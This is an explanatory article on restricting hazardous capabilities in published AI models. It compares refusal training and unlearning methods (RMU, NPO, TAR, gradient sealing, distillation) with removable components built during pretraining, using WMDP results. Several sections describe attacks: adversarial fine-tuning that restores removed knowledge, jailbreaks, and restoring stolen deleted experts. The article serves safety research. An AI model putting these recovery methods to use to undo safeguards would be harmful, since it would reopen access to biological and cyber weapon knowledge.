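# Removing components versus fine-tuning as ways to release AI models without hazardous capabilities

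## Restricted model variants and what publishing weights changes

A restricted variant of an AI model is a version that lacks one named hazardous capability, such as advanced virology, and keeps the rest. Developers have reason to make such variants because much scientific and technical knowledge is dual-use. The knowledge needed to make a vaccine overlaps with the knowledge needed to make a biological weapon, and the skills that protect a computer network are much the same as the skills that break into one. A small group of researchers and defenders needs everything a capable model can do, but most of the public does not, and a few people would misuse it. A developer that can offer only one version must either expose the hazardous capability to everybody or deny it to the people with a legitimate use for it. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues,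 2026) calls this choice the dual-use dilemma.

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) proposed offering two versions of a model. Ordinary users would get one stripped of hazardous knowledge, while virologists, security professionals and red-teamers (people who attack a system to find its faults) would get the full model once the developer had verified their identity and intentions. This proposal was meant for models that run on the developer's own servers. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) extends it to open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and retrain. The public would download the restricted variant, and authorised users would get the full model. Publishing the weights makes it considerably harder to restrict access to hazardous capabilities, for reasons that depend on what the download contains.

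### What a model file contains

Nearly all of the model file is a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights. A neural network passes data through layers of simple processing units called neurons, and each weight sets the strength of a connection between two neurons (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, second *International AI Safety Report*, 2026). Most current language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turn each token into a list of numbers that every layer revises. A transformer layer has two main parts. The attention mechanism brings in information from other relevant tokens, and the multilayer perceptron (MLP) works on each token separately. When an MLP neuron's input matches some pattern, the neuron becomes active and adds to the layer's output.

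A mixture-of-experts model replaces the single MLP in a layer with many smaller ones, the experts, and uses only a few of them for any given token. A small component, the router, does the choosing. It gives every expert a score, keeps the K experts with the highest scores, and adds up their outputs in proportion:

y = Σ gᵢ(x) · Eᵢ(x), summed over the K chosen experts,

where x is the token's current list of numbers, Eᵢ is the i-th expert and gᵢ is the share that the router gives it. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, one of the three models in the experiments of Jin and colleagues, has 40 layers with 256 such experts in each. The router picks eight per token, and one further shared expert processes every token.

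In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model is trained to predict an enormous quantity of text, which gives it most of its knowledge. This stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to Bengio and colleagues. Fine-tuning then trains the model further on a much smaller and more specific set of examples. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that needs less computation, leaves the original weights frozen and trains a small add-on, called an adapter, beside them. For a weight matrix with d rows and d columns, an adapter of rank r has 2dr numbers to train instead of d². With d = 4,096 and r = 16, that is about 131,000 numbers instead of nearly 17 million.

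### Four ways to make a restricted variant

Refusal training is the oldest and most common method. The developer fine-tunes the model on examples in which it declines hazardous requests. This changes the model's weights and how it responds, but the knowledge needed to answer those requests stays encoded in the network.

Unlearning also fine-tunes a finished model, but it aims to remove the knowledge itself. One term in the training objective makes the model perform badly on text about the target subject, and another keeps its behaviour steady on everything else. RMU, the method that most later work uses for comparison, does the first part by pushing the model's internal states on target text towards a random direction. Unlearning changes the values of the model's parameters but not their number. Many of those parameters also support general skills, so the developer has to balance removing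 the target knowledge against preserving those skills.

In structural removal, the developer deletes the neurons, modules or experts that carry the hazardous capability, so the public file is smaller than the private one and does not contain the deleted parameters. The capability must first be localised, either by finding the parts responsible or by training the model so that the capability is concentrated in parts chosen beforehand. Roland and colleagues do the latter during pretraining with gradient routing, which controls which parameters each batch of text may update. Jin and colleagues start from a model that someone else has pretrained. They add eight new experts to each mixture-of-experts layer, train the hazardous knowledge into those experts while letting it fade elsewhere, and then delete them.

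The last method, data filtering, removes hazardous text before pretraining, so the model never learns from it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained several 6.9-billion-parameter models this way, using a list of keywords to flag suspicious documents. The stricter of their two filters removed every flagged document, about 8.4% of the pretraining documents. The milder one, in the last phase of training, passed flagged documents to a small text classifier that could readmit them.

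Filtering produces only the restricted variant, so a developer with two audiences has to train the full model separately. Every further combination of capabilities needs another training run. The main experiment of Roland and colleagues called for five versions of one model, so filtering took five times the training compute of a single run. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, and few developers would pay for several training runs at that scale. Much of the interest in structural removal comes from the fact that one training run yields both versions.

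These methods can be combined. After deleting their added experts, Jin and colleagues run a light round of RMU on the original experts, because some hazardous knowledge remains there and in parts of the model that their relocation step doesn't train, such as attention. Their public model therefore combines structural removal with unlearning, so the deletion alone may not account for its performance.

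### Gating and excision

Once a capability sits in a separate component, the developer can either switch the component off or delete it. Gating is the switch. In the design of Roland and colleagues, each layer has a core MLP plus one small module for each dual-use subject, and the layer's output is

h_out = Σ mᵢ · Eᵢ(h_in),

where mᵢ is 1 if module i is on and 0 if it is off. The core is always on. With four modules there are sixteen possible settings, so a developer could host one copy of the model and serve sixteen capability profiles from it, turning on the virology module for a vetted virologist and leaving it off for everyone else. The weights of the virology module stay on the server throughout. That does no harm as long as the developer alone can set mᵢ.

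In a published model, the user controls how much a gated component contributes. Roland and colleagues gradually scaled a single module's contribution from zero to one, and its capability returned to the level of an ordinary model trained on all the data, with no change in core performance. This control is convenient in a hosted service, but it means that gating offers no protection once the model can be downloaded. The developer has to delete the component from the file before release, which is called excision.

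Test scores do not distinguish gating a component from deleting it. Jin and colleagues gated their added experts by fixing the experts' router scores at minus infinity, so the router could never select them. Wherever they measured both, the gated model scored within one standard error of a model from which they had physically deleted the experts. Gating can therefore stand in for deletion in laboratory experiments, and several of their published figures rely on it. But anyone who wants to know whether a released model is safe to hold has to inspect the file, because either method could produce the same benchmark result.

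Excision also requires the developer to protect the deleted experts from theft. On a test of hazardous biology knowledge, Jin and colleagues' excised Qwen3.5 answered 32.4% of questions correctly. Restoring the deleted experts without changing any other parameter raised this to 80.8%, close to the original model's 83.2%. The design is intended to let authorised users regain this capability, but anyone who stole the experts could also turn the public download into something near the full model. Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025, though they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers.

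### What a user can do with published weights

A company that hosts a model keeps many of its defences outside the weights. It can filter prompts and answers, check identities, keep logs and close accounts. None of these defences apply to a copy that someone downloads and runs themselves. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) points out that even if a developer publishes its filters with the weights, users can trivially disable them. Nobody can monitor what happens on a private machine, either.

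Publishing weights is also permanent. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, then reverted to the earlier version after outside evaluators found the new one excessively sycophantic. Casper and colleagues contrast this with OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which had more than three million downloads a month when they wrote and which OpenAI could not have recalled. Hosting sites can take a model down, which Bengio and colleagues think is a real barrier to casual misuse, but anyone who has kept a copy can still run it or post it elsewhere.

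Most importantly, users can retrain a model once its weights are published. Some would use adversarial fine-tuning, which is further training meant to restore the removed capability. Others may restore part of it by accident, because people routinely put open-weight models through standard post-training to make them follow instructions or suit a particular business. Jin and colleagues list surviving such post-training as one of their three requirements for a removal method. Li and colleagues state in the paper that introduced RMU, an unlearning method, that it does not prevent a model with open weights from relearning the hazardous material.

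The threat model for a restricted variant assumes an attacker who has all the published weights, some computing power, some text on the hazardous subject and as much time as they want. The attacker does not have the full model or any component the developer removed.

### Recovery cost as the aim

No method can guarantee that a capability stays out of a model permanently once its weights are published. Someone with enough data and compute could train another model from scratch, so the resources needed to do that limit the protection any restricted variant can give. Casper and colleagues conclude that safeguards can at best make harmful fine-tuning "sufficiently onerous". This also applies to data filtering, because a filtered model can learn the missing subject later just as it learned everything else. Roland and colleagues expect even filtered models to partly recover the capability if an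 adversary has substantially more data or compute than their own tests allowed.

The useful measure of any of these methods is how much training it takes to bring the capability back, in steps, tokens of text and hours of computing. The result will depend heavily on how hard the researchers tried. Roland and colleagues fine-tuned on 512 passages of hazardous-domain text, about half a million tokens, and say that this represents a limited adversary. O'Brien and colleagues went up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens of biology text, roughly six hundred times as much, though on a larger model. Jin and colleagues used 250 million tokens of ordinary instruction data, but they had removed the life-science material, so they tested accidental recovery. A report that a safeguard "held" in one of these experiments means little unless it also gives the amount of training used.

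The attacks in *Deep Ignorance* were larger than any comparable ones its authors found in earlier work, but each took only about 17 hours on two graphics processors. That is a tiny amount of computing next to the pretraining of a leading model. A determined group with a moderate budget would have access to an amount somewhere in the very wide range between the two.

### WMDP and its floor of 25%

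Most of the experiments measure hazardous knowledge with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) test. The published version of *The WMDP Benchmark* has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. To avoid publishing questions on how to build weapons, Li and colleagues used proxy questions, which cover knowledge that is a precursor to the dangerous material, closely related to it or a component of it. They also removed questions that their experts judged sensitive. To check the proxy, they kept a set of especially hazardous biology questions private and found that models scored about the same on it as on the public test, both before and after unlearning.

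A low score is more informative than a high one. A model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with a weapon. A model with a high score has relevant facts, but Li and colleagues caution that it may still be unable to reason through the steps of building one.

Each question has four options and one right answer, so a model that guesses at random will get about 25% right. This is the floor, because a model could reliably score lower only by recognising correct answers and avoiding them, which would take knowledge. On a set of 868 questions, a model that guesses at random will usually score between about 22% and 28%.

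Raw drops in score can mislead because guessing alone would score about 25%. Jin and colleagues therefore also measure the share of above-chance accuracy that a method removes, (W_B − W) / (W_B − 25), where W_B is the original model's score and W is the score after removal. On Qwen3.5, their method cut the biology score from 83.2% to 32.4%, a fall of 51 points, and the cybersecurity score from 57.6% to 28.2%, a fall of 29 points. The shares removed were similar, at 87% for biology and 90% for cybersecurity, because the original cybersecurity score was closer to chance.

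However, a model can score above chance without knowing any biology. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions. They discarded every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left the 868 mentioned above, and built a second version in which the model never sees the options side by side. On the unfiltered test, a score in the thirties or forties may reflect some remaining knowledge of biology or only skill at taking tests.

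## The case for training a model to refuse or to forget

The main advantage of refusal training and unlearning is that both start from a finished model. A developer that filters its data or builds removable modules during pretraining has to decide which subjects are hazardous before the most expensive stage of training, but testers discover some dangers only by examining the trained model. A fault in a data filter may also only show up at the end of a long training run, and Casper and colleagues note that the developer may then have to retrain from scratch. To address a newly discovered danger by fine-tuning, the developer needs only a sample of text on the subject and a short extra round of training.

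That extra round takes very little compute. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) ran ordinary unlearning on Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, in 90 steps of 40 short passages each. That is about a million tokens, compared with the two trillion Google used to pretrain the model. In their smaller experiments, unlearning also needed few labels, covering less than 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas a filter has to classify all of it.

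Refusal training also lets legitimate users benefit from the model's knowledge. A model that declines hazardous requests can still explain to a student how a virus enters a cell. Unlearning is less precise, and the method that Li and colleagues tested also removed some of their model's knowledge of introductory virology.

### Refusal training

Developers often teach refusal by showing the model pairs of replies. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular way of doing this, each hazardous request x comes with a preferred reply y₁ (a refusal) and a rejected reply y₂ (the harmful answer). Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, write the DPO loss, the quantity that training reduces, as

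L = −(1/β) · E[ log σ( β log (π(y₁|x) / π₀(y₁|x)) − β log (π(y₂|x) / π₀(y₂|x)) ) ]

where E is an average over the training examples, π(y|x) is the probability the model now gives to a reply, and π₀(y|x) is the probability it gave before this training. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how soon the pressure to change levels off.

The loss in refusal training falls as the model becomes more likely to refuse and less likely to give the harmful answer. It doesn't measure what the model knows. Training only changes which reply is more likely, and further training can reverse that change. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi et al., 2024) tested Meta's refusal-trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with five kinds of adversarial fine-tuning. Afterwards, an average of 72.5% of attempts to get harmful answers succeeded.

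### How unlearning works

To make a model unlearn a subject, the developer collects a forget set of text about that subject and a retain set that represents everything else. Li and colleagues built their forget set for biology from papers in PubMed, a database of biomedical research, and the one for cybersecurity from documents on the code-sharing site GitHub. They used Wikipedia articles as the retain set, because text too close to the hazardous subject risked teaching it to the model again. The developer then trains the model on both sets with a loss that has one term for each, tests it on hazardous and general questions, and adjusts the balance between the terms.

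The choice of training text matters a lot. Lee and colleagues struggled to get most methods to work on the standard biology sets. They suspect that the forget and retain sets differed in many ways besides how hazardous they were, so a model could reduce its loss by reacting to those differences and still answer the test questions. They had another model write questions and answers from both sets, which left the subject matter as the main difference.

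RMU acts on the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that its layers revise. Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, give its loss as

L = E‖h(x_F) − c·u‖² + α · E‖h(x_R) − h₀(x_R)‖²

where x_F is a passage from the forget set, x_R is a passage from the retain set, h is the hidden state at one chosen layer, and h₀ is the hidden state at the same layer in a frozen copy of the original model. The developer draws the direction u at random once and then keeps it fixed. The number c sets how far along that direction the target lies.

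The first term, the forget term, shrinks as the hidden states for all hazardous passages move towards the single point c·u, so the later layers receive nearly the same input whatever the passage is about. Dang and colleagues argue mathematically that the model's scores for the next token then become close to random, which is why an RMU-edited model gives wrong or nonsensical answers on the target subject. The second term, the retain term, penalises any change in the hidden states on ordinary text, and α sets the weight of that penalty.

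The right value of c depends on the layer. Dang and colleagues found that the forget term fails to converge when the hidden states are larger than c, which makes RMU less effective in the middle and later layers. Their variant, Adaptive RMU, adjusts c to the size of the hidden states.

Since the loss depends on a single layer, the developer can leave most of the network unchanged. Li and colleagues updated only three layers with CUT, a method closely related to RMU that replaces the random direction with one meant to represent a novice's knowledge. This saved enough memory for them to apply unlearning to a 34-billion-parameter model.

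### Gradient ascent and negative preference optimisation

Gradient ascent is a simpler approach that runs ordinary training in reverse on the forget set. Its loss is

L = E[log π(y|x)],

so reducing the loss makes the hazardous text less and less probable. The trouble is that the logarithm has no lower limit. The push stays about as strong after the model has stopped producing the text, and it keeps moving weights that other skills need. Zhang and colleagues call the result catastrophic collapse: general performance quickly drops to zero and the model writes gibberish.

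Their alternative, negative preference optimisation (NPO), takes the DPO loss and drops the preferred reply, which leaves only examples of what the model should not write:

L = (2/β) · E[ log(1 + (π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))^β) ]

This loss cannot fall below zero. NPO updates the model in the same direction as gradient ascent, but multiplies each passage's update by a weight of 2r^β / (1 + r^β), where r is the ratio π/π₀. At the start r is 1 and the weight is 1, so the two methods begin identically. With β = 1, once a passage has fallen to a hundredth of its original probability, the weight is about 0.02 and the passage contributes very little to further updates.

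Zhang and colleagues tested this on TOFU, a benchmark of biographies of 200 fictitious authors. Earlier methods struggled to make a model forget even 10% of the authors, while NPO-based methods gave reasonable results at 50%. This is good evidence that NPO is more stable than gradient ascent, but weaker evidence about forgetting hazardous science, because invented biographies have few connections to anything else the model knows.

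*Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes NPO, which works on the model's output probabilities, from RMU, which works on its internal states. Both are short rounds of fine-tuning on existing weights.

### Shared parameters

The main objection to all of these methods is that they adjust parameters that also serve general ability. One worry is that this will damage that ability, but on average the damage can be small. When Tamirisa and colleagues applied RMU to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, its score on the WMDP biology questions fell from 70.5% to 31.2%, while its score on the unrelated subjects in MMLU, a broad four-choice test of academic knowledge, fell only from 67.3% to 65.8%. The losses are probably larger in neighbouring subjects, but the retain term seems to preserve most of the ability it is meant to protect.

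Researchers have also tried to make the edit more selective. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) criticises RMU for pushing hidden states in a random direction regardless of what each feature does. Its method scores features by their importance to the hazardous text and sets the target along those it selects.

A more serious worry is that fine-tuning leaves the knowledge in the shared parameters and only blocks access to it, so that a little more training restores access. The fine-tuning attacks in the same experiment brought the RMU-edited model back to 64.9% on average. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) attributes this to the fact that much of the change RMU makes to hidden states is along their principal directions, those in which they vary most, where changes are easy to reverse. The proposed fix removes these directions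 from the hidden state before computing the forget term, so that training changes the hidden states in directions that are harder to restore.

### Training against future fine-tuning

Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), the method that Tamirisa and colleagues proposed, makes later fine-tuning part of the training problem. The developer first gives the model an ordinary safeguard, then minimises

λ₁ · E[ L_TR(attack(θ)) ] + λ₂ · L_retain(θ)

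where θ stands for the model's weights, attack(θ) for the weights after a simulated attack, and the two λs set the balance. At each of 750 steps, the procedure runs simulated attacks of 64 fine-tuning steps on hazardous text. It measures the tamper-resistance loss L_TR on the attacked weights, and then adjusts the original weights so that the next simulated attack will do worse. Tracing the exact effect of every original weight through 64 steps of training may not be feasible, so TAR treats the attack as a fixed shift added to the weights. The retain term keeps general performance and hidden states on ordinary text close to where they were.

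The choice of L_TR was crucial. Tamirisa and colleagues first tried making the attacker's prediction error as large as possible, but the model learned to produce enormous errors only for the attacker's first few steps, after which the attack recovered quickly. Maximising entropy, which means making the attacked model's predictions as uncertain as possible, worked better and eventually held back the simulated attacks at every step.

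They then tested the finished models against 26 fine-tuning attacks in biology and 24 in each of the other subjects. Most attacks ran for 500 steps, and many used settings or data absent from TAR's training. The table gives WMDP scores in per cent, with the last column in percentage points.

| Subject | Original model | TAR before attacks | TAR after attacks (average) | Fall in general score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
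| Biology | 70.5 | 28.1 | 35.2 | 12.6 |
| Chemistry | 47.8 | 28.4 | 27.1 | 11.7 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 23.6 | 28.6 | 7.5 |

These averages are close to chance, and much better than any earlier method achieved in the same tests. However, the general score fell by 10.6 points on average, a loss that few developers would accept in a competitive market. Protection was also less consistent against kinds of fine-tuning unlike those in the simulations, so some failures are not visible in the average. Lee and colleagues later tried TAR on their own models and, in the time they spent, did not find settings that kept general performance reasonable.

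TAR did less for refusal. After five fine-tuning attacks, harmful requests succeeded 63.9% of the time on average, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary refusal-trained model. The score on a test of conversational ability fell from 8.1 to 6.3. This is a small improvement in safety for a considerable loss of ability, perhaps because a refusal-trained model still has the knowledge and the attacker only has to train it to answer.

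### Gradient sealing

More recently, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) try to weaken the learning signal itself in *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*. They observe that unlearning controls a model's current outputs but doesn't limit how fast the model can learn. Two models that give identical answers can respond very differently to the same training step, because the response depends on the gradient, the signal that determines how training changes each weight.

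Gradient-Sealed Unlearning (GSU) uses a property of the gates inside a model's MLP layers. Each gate computes a number u from its input and passes it through a function called SiLU. The gradient reaching the gate's weights is proportional to the slope of that function at u. The slope is 0.5 when u is 0, about −0.03 when u is −5, and about −0.0004 when u is −10. A gate with a strongly negative u therefore hardly changes during fine-tuning.

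The developer briefly trains a copy of the model on hazardous text, records which gates become more active, and discards the copy. It then trains the original model using a loss with three terms. One suppresses hazardous answers and another preserves ordinary ones. The third, the seal loss, is the average of max(0, u − τ)² over the selected gates, where u is a gate's value and τ is a negative threshold. It pushes u down until it is below τ and then has no further effect on that gate.

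The results on the WMDP questions were encouraging but hard to interpret. Li, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned protected versions of Zephyr-7B, an open-weight model, on hazardous text that the defence had not used. After 125 steps, the sealed model scored 34.1% on biology and 30.2% on cybersecurity, compared with 65.4% and 43.8% for the undefended model. But plain RMU scored 34.8% on biology under the same attack, and it did slightly better than GSU on two other summary measures. Tamirisa and colleagues had used other attacks to bring a different RMU-edited model back to 64.9%. The attack in the sealing experiment may have been too mild to distinguish a strong defence from a weak one.

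GSU was also tested on TOFU, where the goal was to stop models from learning about authors they had never seen. It came first or second in 34 of 36 comparisons. The extraction score measures how readily a model reproduces the target answers. On Llama-3.2-1B, GSU cut this score from 50.1% to 27.9%, taking the highest value an attacker could reach without badly damaging the model. On Qwen3.5-9B, the largest model tested, it gave no useful protection when the attacker had different facts about the same authors. After five passes through the data, the sealed model reached 92.9% and the undefended one reached 90.9%.

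The seal was only partial. On one smaller model, Li, Wang and colleagues found that the average slope at the selected gates fell by about 24% on hazardous text and 11% on ordinary text. A reduction of that size would slow learning a little, and an attacker could compensate with more training.

### Distilling the unlearned model into new weights

Lee and colleagues offer the best answer in the case for fine-tuning to the objection that knowledge stays in the weights. They agree that it does, and propose transferring the unlearned model's behaviour to other weights.

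Their first experiment shows why. They pretrained a 100-million-parameter model on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, with Korean as the capability to remove. A second model, the oracle, was pretrained only on the English. They then fine-tuned the bilingual model until its outputs matched the oracle's almost perfectly on both Korean and English text, which is as good as unlearning can get when judged by outputs. They also trained a third model, starting from random weights, to imitate the oracle in the same way.

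Lee and colleagues then trained all three models on Korean for 500 steps, or about eight million tokens. They repeated this at ten learning rates and recorded the attacker's best result at each point. The formerly bilingual model relearned Korean quickly, while the model that began with random weights took about as long as the oracle. They found the same pattern with a 300-million-parameter model that had to lose multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction. Models that behave almost identically can therefore differ greatly in how easily they regain a capability, because of the weights they started with.

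No developer has an oracle to copy, so the next experiment used ordinary unlearned models as teachers. Lee and colleagues used RMU and two output-based methods to make models unlearn either Korean or multiplication and division. They then trained a randomly initialised model of the same size to match each teacher's output probabilities, a process called distillation. The teacher's outputs reflect its ability in English or addition, but little of what unlearning has suppressed. In every case the new model relearned the missing capability more slowly than its teacher, and in some cases almost as slowly as a model pretrained on perfectly filtered data. Results depended on how good the teacher was, and RMU was the weakest method in arithmetic, where its teacher scored only 62% on the skills it was supposed to keep.

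Distilling into a blank model costs about as much as pretraining one, so they also developed a cheaper version, Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs (UNDO). It damages the unlearned model and then repairs it:

θ_new = (1 − α) · θ_unlearned + α · β · N

Here N is random noise and β is its scale. The fraction α sets how much of the old weights to destroy, from none at 0 to all at 1. The developer then trains the damaged model to imitate the unlearned model, its teacher, until it recovers at least 95% of the teacher's performance on the skills to keep.

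A larger α gave more protection but needed more repair. For Korean, this trade-off was roughly linear and even α = 0.2 helped noticeably, while for arithmetic, values below 0.55 brought little benefit. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the resistance of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60–80% as much compute and labels for 0.01% of the data. In both tasks, it also resisted 500 steps of relearning better than two earlier methods designed for robustness.

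The results on real hazardous knowledge were weaker. Lee and colleagues applied UNDO to Gemma-2-2B with α = 0.25, then tried to recover the knowledge with seven attacks. The model resisted these better than one treated with unlearning alone, in both biology and cybersecurity. But MMLU accuracy fell by 4.88% on average, and the overall trade-off between protection and general ability was about the same as with rival methods. They could not use a stronger setting because at α = 0.6, which had worked well on the small models, Gemma scored 25% on MMLU after repair, no better than guessing.

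"Distillation Robustifies Unlearning" attributes UNDO's weaker results on Google's model to too little training. The repair used 300 million tokens, or 0.015% of what Google used for pretraining, while the small models needed 20–35% of their original data at a noise level of α = 0.6. The explanation is plausible, and a large developer could test it, but nobody has yet shown UNDO working with that much repair training on a model of useful size. If a leading model also needed to repeat a fifth of its pretraining, fine-tuning would no longer be cheap.

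The economics look better for developers that already distil large models into smaller ones to save running costs, because their only extra expense would be the unlearning. Such a developer could apply unlearning to a copy of the large model, distil that copy into the public model, and keep the original for vetted users.

### Hosted models

Most of the objections above assume that an attacker can retrain the weights. An attacker targeting a hosted model usually just sends prompts and reads answers, so ordinary fine-tuning may well be enough. Li and colleagues argue for unlearning mainly in this setting. Unlearning leaves little hazardous knowledge to extract, even if a user gets past the model's refusals. In a test with only two questions, an automated search for adversarial prompts jailbroke the original Yi-34B model in fewer than 50 steps, while the version unlearned with CUT was still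 producing gibberish after 2,500. Dang and colleagues also found RMU-edited models robust to such attacks, and argue that the randomised hidden states make it hard for an attacker to work out which prompt changes would help.

The safeguard also doesn't have to remove all the risk by itself. Concordia AI and Z.AI (2026) say in their *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that restricted access and built-in safeguards reduce the risk of a hosted model, so its developer can accept a higher level of dangerous capability than a developer that publishes weights. Concordia AI works on AI safety and governance, and Z.AI is a Chinese developer of open-weight models, so this is a concession from organisations with reason to favour open release.

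Some providers let customers fine-tune a hosted model, which could bring hazardous knowledge back. Li and colleagues suggest that the provider could run unlearning again on the customer's version before deploying it.

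## The case for building removable parts during pretraining

Lee and colleagues' bilingual models suggest that a capability is hard to remove from weights that have already learned it. A developer can try to avoid this problem by deciding before pretraining which weights will learn the hazardous subject. If the knowledge is stored only in those weights, deleting them removes it, and the remaining model should resemble one that never trained on the subject.

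A model with N removable parts has 2^N possible combinations of capabilities, and a single training run yields all of them. Data filtering needs a separate run for each combination, so building removable parts saves more runs as the number of subjects grows. The online essay *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering* lists sixteen kinds of knowledge that a developer might want to control separately. Producing every combination by filtering would take 65,536 runs, though nobody needs that many variants.

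Researchers have published three closely related methods since 2024: gradient routing, selective gradient masking (SGTM) and gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM). The work comes from overlapping groups at Anthropic, AE Studio (a technology company) and MATS (a training programme for AI safety researchers). Alex Cloud is an author of all three papers, so their results are not fully independent.

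### Choosing which weights learn from which text

In the forward pass of a training step, the model predicts the next token of some text. In the backward pass, the training software works back through the network from the prediction error to calculate a gradient for each weight. Normally, every piece of text can change every weight used in the forward pass.

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed blocking or weakening this signal at chosen points, depending on what the text is about. They calculate the gradient at each unit of the network as

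∂L/∂v = Σ α(v,u) · ∂L/∂u · ∂u/∂v, summed over every unit u that receives v's output,

where L is the loss, v is one unit's output, and α(v,u) is a number that the developer sets for each connection and each kind of text. With every α at 1, this is ordinary training. With an α of 0, no learning signal passes back along that connection. The forward pass stays the same.

Expand, Route, Ablate is a procedure for removing a capability. The developer adds new neurons to some layers of an untrained model. During pretraining, the developer reduces or blocks the changes that selected tokens in hazardous text make to the original neurons in those layers, so most of what the layers learn from those tokens is stored in the new neurons. The developer then deletes the new neurons and briefly fine-tunes the model on ordinary text to repair the damage.

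Deleting a removable part could do large damage to a model's general performance. In a 0.7-billion-parameter model, Cloud and colleagues routed 20 tokens, including "virus", "genome" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on biology papers and by 1.94 on ordinary web text. After 32 steps of repair on web text and 20 steps of retraining on two biology papers, the loss was still 0.18 higher on biology and 0.03 higher on web text than before the deletion. This suggests that the deleted neurons held some of the model's biology knowledge, but the comparison is uneven because the repair used more text than the retraining.

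*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) attributes much of the loss in performance to where the mask acts. Blocking the signal at a neuron's output also keeps it from reaching the earlier weights behind that neuron. On hazardous text, the paper's method, SGTM, calculates every gradient as usual but discards those for the ordinary weights before the update, so the text changes only the designated neurons and attention heads. When each method was used to remove biology from a model trained on Wikipedia, the original form of gradient routing produced a model that performed about as well as a filtered model a fifth of the way through training. SGTM came much closer to normal performance.

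Roland and colleagues' method, GRAM, adds a separate small module for each hazardous subject beside the core MLP in every layer. The table shows how each method processes batches of virology text and general text during training.

| Method | Virology: weights that run | Virology: weights that change | General text: weights that run | General text: weights that change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient routing | All | Mainly the new neurons in the chosen layers; all weights in other layers | All | All |
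| SGTM | All | Only the designated weights | All except the designated weights | All except the designated weights |
| GRAM | Core and virology module | Virology module every time; core half the time | Core, plus one random module a fifth of the time | All weights that ran |

Roland and colleagues used these proportions for GRAM on real scientific text. "Core" here includes everything outside the modules, such as the attention mechanism.

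SGTM runs some general text without the designated weights, which trains the rest of the model to work without them. In the Wikipedia experiment, Shilov and colleagues did this for only 10% of the non-biology text. They treated the other 90% as unlabelled, so training used and updated all the weights on that text.

### Absorption

Under that rule, any hazardous document in the unlabelled text can train the whole model. But Cloud and colleagues found that unlabelled text on the target subject still mostly trains the designated part, an effect they call absorption.

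Their explanation is that training on labelled text first builds features in the designated neurons that help predict text about the subject. Those neurons also run on unlabelled text about the same subject, where they already reduce the error. This leaves little for training to correct, so the same features don't develop elsewhere.

In an experiment with a 303-million-parameter model, the effect extended to related tokens. Cloud and colleagues routed only one token, "California", to one of the numbers in the model's hidden state. After training, the tokens most closely associated with that number included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento".

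Absorption depends on the designated neurons being active when the model trains on unlabelled text. In DEMix, an earlier design, each kind of text has its own expert, and only one expert per layer runs at a time. Cloud and colleagues compared DEMix with their own method, gradient routing, on a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. They tried to remove the model's ability with stories that mention forests or trees. Deleting the DEMix expert for those stories made the model worse at them only when the researchers had labelled every one. Otherwise, the general expert had learned from the unlabelled ones, along with a much larger body of other text. With partial labels, gradient routing removed the ability better than data filtering, but performance on other stories fell as the amount of routed text increased.

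Shilov and colleagues measured how much unlabelled data leaks into the weights that are kept. They trained a 64-million-parameter model on 1.2 billion tokens of children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the capability to remove, and left a fifth of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the removable part, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on all the English and only 965,000 tokens of Spanish. In effect, less than 1% of the unlabelled Spanish had leaked into the remaining weights. A data filter's leakage is always 100% on this measure, because the model learns normally from whatever the filter misses. With the removable part, leakage fell as they increased the model from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

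They also looked at the gradients in a trained SGTM model with all masking turned off. Spanish text produced much larger gradients in the designated weights than English text did, as expected if absorption occurs. In the other weights, the two languages produced gradients of similar size, which is hard to reconcile with so little leakage. Shilov and colleagues suspect that the direction of the gradients matters as well as their size, but they haven't tested this.

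### How SGTM copes with label errors

Absorption is the main reason to prefer routing over filtering when labels are unreliable, as they usually are. Shilov and colleagues cite the classifier from *Deep Ignorance*, which flagged 98% of the hazardous biology documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. A stricter classifier would have removed less of the useful text but missed more of the hazardous material.

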